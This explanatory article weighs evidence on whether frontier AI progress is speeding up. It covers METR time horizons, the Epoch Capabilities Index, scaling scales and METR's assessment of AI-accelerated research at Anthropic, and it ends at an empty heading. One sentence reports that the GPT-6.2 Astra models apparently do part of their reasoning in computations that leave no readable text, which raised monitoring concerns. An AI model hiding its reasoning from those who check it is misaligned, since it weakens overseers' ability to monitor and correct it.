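# The pace of AI capability growth: the evidence on whether it is speeding up or slowing down

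## What it means for AI progress to speed up or slow down

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text and code and help with research have become far more capable since 2019. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about whether this improvement is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. The debate is mostly about *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given date, and most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what "faster" means, because the same results can look like acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown depending on the units used.

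### From text generation to agents

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could barely write a coherent paragraph. Developers found two everyday uses for its successors: code completion, in which a model proposes the next lines while a programmer types, and chat assistants, which ChatGPT popularized at the end of 2022. In both cases the model produced a short output and a person decided what to do with it.

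The length of the tasks that models can finish gives a rough idea of what happened next. METR, a research group in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put GPT-2 at 2 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), takes the later figures from METR's chart: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023); 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), OpenAI's first "reasoning model"; 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025); and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

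To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 more often gave up too early, and on harder tasks. A model that recovers from its mistakes can work for longer, and this made the *agent* practical. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps with tools, such as a code editor or a browser, to complete a task.

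By 2026 AI companies were promoting their agents by how long they could work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page, from June, describes a model that works for days at a time, hands parts of a job to subagents and checks its own work. In July OpenAI released an agent that it said could "stay with complex projects for hours", according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes larger claims from November. In one experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. In another, a similar team of agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Both results are Anthropic's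 own accounts, and a better model, more agents and better surrounding software could each have contributed to the shorter time.

At the start of December 2026, three companies are nearly tied for the most capable AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking at its most expensive setting, and that the leaders tie at the next setting down. Astra equals Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

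### How developers build and run these models

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and after each guess a training program shifts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. The model's command of language and most of its factual knowledge come from this stage. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

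Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to produce *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) explains that developers can read and check those steps, although reports suggest that the Astra models do part of this work in internal computations that leave no readable text. Longer reasoning uses more *inference compute*, the computation a model needs to run after it has been trained. Customers can choose how much to buy. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra has five effort levels, from "low" to "max" in TecAdmin's list.

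An agent also needs a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can greatly change its benchmark score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another, according to figures from the benchmark's organisers that thezvi reproduces. If someone compared a spring result from the weaker harness with an autumn result from the stronger one, they would see a gain of about 30 points even though the model had not improved. Changes in effort level can mislead in the same way.

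### Why the answer depends on the scale

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete grows from 1 hour to 2, then to 4, then to 8, at equal intervals. Progress measured in hours is accelerating, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, but progress measured in doublings is steady at one per interval. If the length at time *t* is *h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*), where *D* is the *doubling time*, then log₂ *h* rises in a straight line with slope 1/*D*. Progress would accelerate on this logarithmic scale only if *D* shrank, so that going from 4 hours to 8 took less time than going from 1 to 2.

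A series can speed up on one of the two scales and slow down on the other. If the values are 1, 2, 3.5 and 5.5 hours, the gains in hours grow (1, 1.5, 2) while the ratios between successive values fall (2, 1.75, about 1.57). One commentator could call this an acceleration and another a slowdown without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Percentage scores bring a different distortion, because a score cannot pass 100%. Statisticians often measure ability in *logits*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success: ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. One logit more multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Here is a model series whose ability rises by exactly one logit a year, on a test where every question is equally hard:

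| Year | Ability relative to the test (logits) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |

Although ability grew evenly throughout, the scores would appear to take off in the second year and slow down in the fourth. Two more years of the same growth in ability would add only 7 points and then 3.

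The two examples can also describe the same progress. Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of success with a logistic curve, which depends on the logarithm of the agent's time horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate and the curve is equally steep for every model, the logit of the success rate on any given task rises by the same amount each year. Plotted over time, this progress would be exponential in hours, linear in doublings and S-shaped in the percentage success rate.

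MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to astronomy, shows the pattern in real data. Lee reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Guessing yields 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The last two gains, 2.3 points and 1.5 points, look like a slowdown, but they are almost equal, at roughly 0.47 and 0.45, when the scores are rescaled to the usable range from 25% to 93% and converted to logits. This is weak evidence of steady progress, since Lee notes that differences this close to the ceiling could be random noise. MMLU has reached *saturation*, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the exam no longer separates them.

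Once a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and the new scores don't continue the old series. MMLU's lead author helped to write a successor, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4% at its release in early 2025. That was far below the 90% models had reached on MMLU because the new test was harder. Scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* treats this as the central obstacle to drawing any long trend. A common scale has to be built from other information, such as the time people need for each task or a statistical link between tests that the same models have taken.

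Progress can also be measured by the cost of reaching a given score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That would be a modest step on a chart of top scores, but it would mean that the cost of a given score fell by more than two-thirds in under three months.

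Saying that AI progress is accelerating means little without specifying the scale on which the rate has risen, because no scale is the natural one. Hours suit a manager deciding what work to hand over to AI. Doublings and logits are better for checking whether the process behind the gains has changed, since steady improvement appears as a straight line on those scales.

### Level, rate, acceleration and effect

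Even when people agree on the scale, they often confuse four questions: how capable AI is, how fast its capability is growing, whether that growth is getting faster, and how AI affects the world. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap." He was describing a level of capability, and perhaps a large step up to it, which could fit a rising, constant or falling rate of growth. A single model can show the level, but measuring the rate takes at least two models, and detecting a change in the rate takes at least three.

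Changes in the rate are also much harder to measure. If each reading has an independent error of size σ, the difference between two readings has an error of σ√2, and a comparison of two successive differences has an error of σ√6, nearly two and a half times that of a single reading. Some of the error cancels in METR's data because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the values of all models together. They trust the slope of the trend more than the figure for any one model. The error doesn't cancel for the newest model when it solves nearly every task in the set. Claude Opus 4.6's measured task length was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and this result did much to spread the impression that progress was speeding up. Because the interval around this estimate is wide, Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real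 or a statistical artefact.

AI's effects on the world don't always follow its test scores closely. By 2018, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but, according to Second Thoughts, were still useless for most tasks. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but Every, a company of 30 people, tried it on their own coding, writing and design work and reported that nobody on the team loved it, as quoted by thezvi. Others in the same round-up, many of them working on hard mathematics, were delighted. Steady progress may also have sudden effects when a model crosses a threshold, for example when its error rate falls far enough that people stop checking every line of its work.

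### Which models count

The frontier, meaning the best model from any company, can advance at a different rate from one company's models. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, it said the model was a big leap over its earlier ones and level with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta is right, its own models improved sharply while the frontier stayed where it was, though The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) warns that companies can game benchmarks. The number of releases is also a poor measure of the pace of progress. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, but The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis considered its gain over Carbon small.

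Companies also hold models back. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a handful of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, less than three months later. Between those dates, the *public frontier*, which counts only released models, lay behind the best model in existence. Safeguards can also create a gap without a delay in release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public one. The state of the art on a test of hacking skill would therefore depend on whether the public or the restricted version was tested.

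Changes in the delay before release can distort the apparent pace of progress. If a company's internal models improve at a constant rate, but over a year it shortens the wait before release from six months to three, the public sees fifteen months of progress in twelve. Progress appears 25% faster even though its pace inside the company hasn't changed. Lengthening delays would make progress look slower than it was.

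### Four views of the pace

Some people think AI progress sped up once, in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, and has continued steadily at that faster rate since. Others think AI now does enough AI research to speed up its own development, which would increase the rate further. Some researchers argue that progress will instead slow, because each gain takes more computation, data and money than the one before, and these inputs will become harder to expand. Others argue that tests made up of tidy, self-contained tasks overstate how much AI has improved at real work.

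## The view that progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since

The main evidence that AI progress sped up only once, in 2024, is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. If this view is right, two years of progress at the faster rate are enough to explain the striking results of 2026.

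### How the index puts old and new models on one scale

A single benchmark can tell models apart only over a limited range of ability. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a 1,000-question test. If the questions are about equally hard, the test measures ability precisely near that difficulty but hardly at all elsewhere. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range, but less precisely. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

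To link one benchmark to the next, Epoch borrows a method from psychologists and examiners. Item response theory, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines it, is a family of mathematical models that link people's answers to a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge. In a common version, the chance that test-taker *i* passes item *j* is

P(pass) = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

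Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73% if *a* is 1, and to 88% if *a* is 2.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same curve to whole benchmarks, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. A model's score on a benchmark is modelled as σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The paper estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently. The index now uses 41 benchmarks.

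Two tests can be joined through a model that took both. For example, an old test X and a new test Y might both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on X, which puts it 2 units above the old model, because σ(2) is 88%. It scores 27% on Y, which puts Y's difficulty 1 unit above its capability, because σ(−1) is 27%. The newest model scores 73% on Y, which puts it 1 unit above Y's difficulty. The newest model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the two never took the same test. In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, and the fit balances all the links.

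The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. According to Epoch, eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table lists some of the models that set a record, either overall or among models of their type. The last column gives the value, on each model's release date, of the straight line Epoch fitted to the record-setting reasoning models. All scores come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 except the last, which Epoch published later that month on its page about GPT-6 Astra.

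| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
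| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster than the 14 to 15 points a year Epoch estimates, but Astra's score was within the 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171 that Epoch's trend line gives for early September. It was 1.7 points above the middle of that interval, about six weeks ahead of the trend. The same line reaches 168 in mid-November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which tie on the index, came out.

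Progress before and after GPT-5 supports the view of a steady pace. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But comparisons over short periods depend heavily on where they start. If the first period began with o1, which was well above the trend line, its rate would be only 11.5 points a year, and the 16 points a year that followed would look like an acceleration.

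OpenAI's figure is close to these. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's 14 since late 2024. Most of the difference comes from the choice of dates, since Epoch's scores also give about 16 points a year when counted from GPT-5. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its version than on Epoch's, but this gap would raise the rate only if it grew over time.

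Insiders' impressions have varied more than the index. In April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of the trend line, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow" and promises*. Frequent changes of leader can make progress seem fast. The lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

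### Epoch's comparison of eight growth curves

A straight line can fit a series well even when another curve would fit it better, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built from question-by-question results with item response theory, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

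| Curve | Form | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rate rises by equal amounts |
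| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at a finite date, *t*₀ |

A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Before running the comparison, Epoch chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between records so that more frequent releases would not look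 like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out observations in turn changed the ranking of the curves.

On the ECI, the METR measure and the mathematics index, the single line predicted poorly. The reasoning split did best across the three, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, however, a single line fit best and there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. A lack of data could also explain it, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

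The study does not establish a precise growth rate, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. They give similar values over the two or three years of data and very different ones later. The September scores also cannot distinguish steady growth from a gradual acceleration. If the slope for reasoning models had risen gradually from 11 to 17 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, instead of holding at 14, the series would have dipped below a straight line between its end points by at most 1.3 points. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is 6.5 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it has been steady since.

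All three measures that show a speed-up also lean towards programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have focused on improving their models' performance in them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Reasoning models and the date of the break

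Two analyses date the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95 that month. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data from 149 models up to December 2025, dates the change to 8 April and estimates that progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. At first sight, this is too early for reasoning models to be the cause.

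Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch required the two segments to meet at the break. The fit could not include a sudden jump, so it approximated one by starting the steeper segment early. The separate lines in Epoch's September analysis do allow a jump. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at about 132.6, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The April date is also very uncertain. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

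Other evidence ties the faster pace to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues note that every model to raise the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, a larger model without step-by-step reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below what o1 had reached two months earlier. OpenAI has since published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from these figures that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. Toby Ord, who researches the economics of scaling, suspects that the pattern in the figures may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

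Epoch points out that developers also began running their models with more computation and using more reinforcement learning in the same few months as the shift to reasoning models, so the data cannot separate these causes.

OpenAI's figures also give a reason to doubt that the pace will stay steady. They show pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and this second source of gains should add to the first. The best ECI score rose at about 19 points a year from GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 to GPT-6 Astra in September. But GPT-5.3 Codex was a point below the trend line and Astra was nearly two points above it, and differences of that size are common in the series.

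The older scores in Epoch's study suggest that progress in 2024 may have returned to roughly its earlier pace after an unusually slow year. The best score rose from 109.0 for GLaM, a Google model of December 2021, to 125.8 for GPT-4 fifteen months later, a rate of about 13 points a year. It then rose by only 1.5 points in the thirteen months to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The Decoder likewise describes GPT-4 as an outlier at its launch that then led the index for about a year. This interpretation is uncertain, however, because GLaM's score has an interval of 89 to 116 and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

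### Whether the index can reveal a change of pace

The ECI has no natural unit, so a change in its slope could be an artefact of the scale. The choice of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as fixed points cannot cause such a change, because moving or stretching the whole scale changes every slope in the same proportion. The later rate would still be about twice the earlier one. The formula also contains no release dates, so it does not favour a straight line over time.

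Uneven stretching would be a more serious problem. In the example of tests X and Y, the newest model was 4 units above the old one when both slopes were 1. If Y's slope were 2, the same scores would put the newest model only 3 units above. Errors in the slopes of recent benchmarks could therefore make recent progress look faster or slower than it was. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

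METR's time horizons, which are based on how long people need for each task rather than on the ECI's formula, give this view some support. Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation with their capability scores accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. The doubling time of the horizons also shortened in 2024, by a similar factor. The two measures are only partly independent, however, because both give a lot of weight to technical tasks.

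Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true rate of progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. A few months of fast gains on the ECI are therefore weak evidence of a new acceleration. The 2024 break has better support. In Epoch's analysis of data to December 2025, two segments scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. That analysis did not compare the two segments with a smooth exponential, but the April study later did.

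### Re-estimated scores and unreleased models

Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release. In the data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and led GPT-5.2 by 2 points. By September 2026 its score had fallen to 153.1, just behind GPT-5.2. The revision cut the apparent rate of progress between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from about 14 points a year to 11. Such revisions affect the long-run slope much less, because it is estimated from many models.

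The series also mixes cheaper and more expensive versions of models. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation to answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while the standard GPT-5.5, released on the same day, scored 158.7. Starting from GPT-5, scores rose about 12 points a year if the endpoint is the standard GPT-5.5, and 16.5 points a year if it is the Pro version. The ECI does not account for price, so some of the measured progress may come from spending more on each answer.

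Epoch's series doesn't include unreleased models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, argued that even Claude Mythos Preview was near the trend. The public scores make this plausible. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, it would have scored about 162.5 in early April, when the trend line was at 159.6 and the top of the prediction interval was 164.2. That would have put it almost three points, or eleven weeks, ahead of the line, but still within the normal scatter.

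A fixed lead of that kind does not change the slope. If the lead were growing, the resulting acceleration would not appear in the public scores, but Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, could show it because it includes the company's unreleased models.

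## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to an estimate METR published in November 2026. METR, an outside group that measures time horizons, based the estimate on Anthropic's internal data and credited most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. This is the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but it is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published assessment.

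### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The nonprofit takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with about 15 employees, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. The evidence also includes headcount, the volume of code, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys (list reproduced by thezvi).

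The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the detailed description of the data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the share of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. METR kept the right to disclose where its findings depended on missing evidence, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

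Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a public account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

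### The estimate of twice the earlier pace

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025, then repeated the calculation in other ways.

| Calculation | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
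| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old rate. METR found that the company's benchmark scores rose about as much in the past year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only random scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Changing the method moves the estimate between 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, and 2.9. Most of the alternatives came out close to 2, however, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who reviewed the assessment and its critics in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and NDTV reports some disagreement about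 it within the team.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October respectively. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that Anthropic published with that model, had estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to added data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, but the internal models make that harder to believe.

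### Catching up, or a single jump

Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable change. The best score from any company has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. Both results could be right if Anthropic was behind its rivals and has been catching up. For example, if the best score rises by 15 points a year, a company that has been gaining 12 points a year and is 5 points behind must gain 20 points to catch up over the next year. Its pace would rise by two-thirds with no change in the pace of the best score.

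METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, fits this explanation. Another possible explanation, also from METR, is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a misleading standard. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the speed-up against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

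Toby Ord, who also questioned OpenAI's pretraining figures, reads the same scores as a jump followed by more modest growth. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. A straight line fitted to scores from before and after such a gain is too steep. When Ord allows for this, the speed-up falls to about 1.4, which matches the figure for all developers, though he reached it by a different method. Roughly, if Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year and a faster pace accounts for 1.4 of them, the jump accounts for the other half-year.

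A jump of that size is plausible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, estimated that the model gained more than eight months of normal progress in two months, about six months more than expected. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic had used more compute for Mythos than its usual trend predicts. If so, later models might return to a slower pace, though perhaps still a faster one than before.

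The later models give some reason to doubt that this has happened. If growth had fallen back to its old rate after Mythos, adding newer models would normally have pulled the estimate down, but it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw compute figures that outsiders lacked, and it is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. This evidence does not fully answer Ord, because compute that grows steadily over several years can still arrive in large steps, and the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. His figure of 1.4 also lies within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. He and METR agree that there was an acceleration but disagree about its size.

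Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much weight that evidence deserves.

Even a correct estimate would apply only to well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a known answer. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR accepts that it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. It could also miss some improvement. METR notes that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has recently solved famous open problems.

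### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations. The most obvious was growth in training compute. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but this was already true before October 2025, and steady growth would not by itself make progress faster than before. Compute would have had to grow faster, and METR did not find that it had. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, METR concluded that none of these could explain why it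 has lasted so long.

The timing also fits this view, since scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. This is weak evidence on its own, because many other things changed at Anthropic in the same months. Employees also gave METR examples. One said that colleagues had found very promising research directions only because they could hand Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

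The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising inputs explain much of the gain. Anthropic has had more money to spend, with revenue in the second quarter of 2026 nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, according to figures in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also expand its staff, data and compute for small experiments. METR looked at headcount and compute in several areas, but the public version does not show how it ruled them out.

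The dispute is also partly about what counts as an input. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of agents on research tasks, its spending rises, but the agents' work is also what METR means by AI's contribution. One could therefore attribute the resulting progress to either higher spending or automation. To separate them, we would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought if the company had spent it on people, or on agents from a year earlier.

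### Why 12-fold productivity can mean twofold progress

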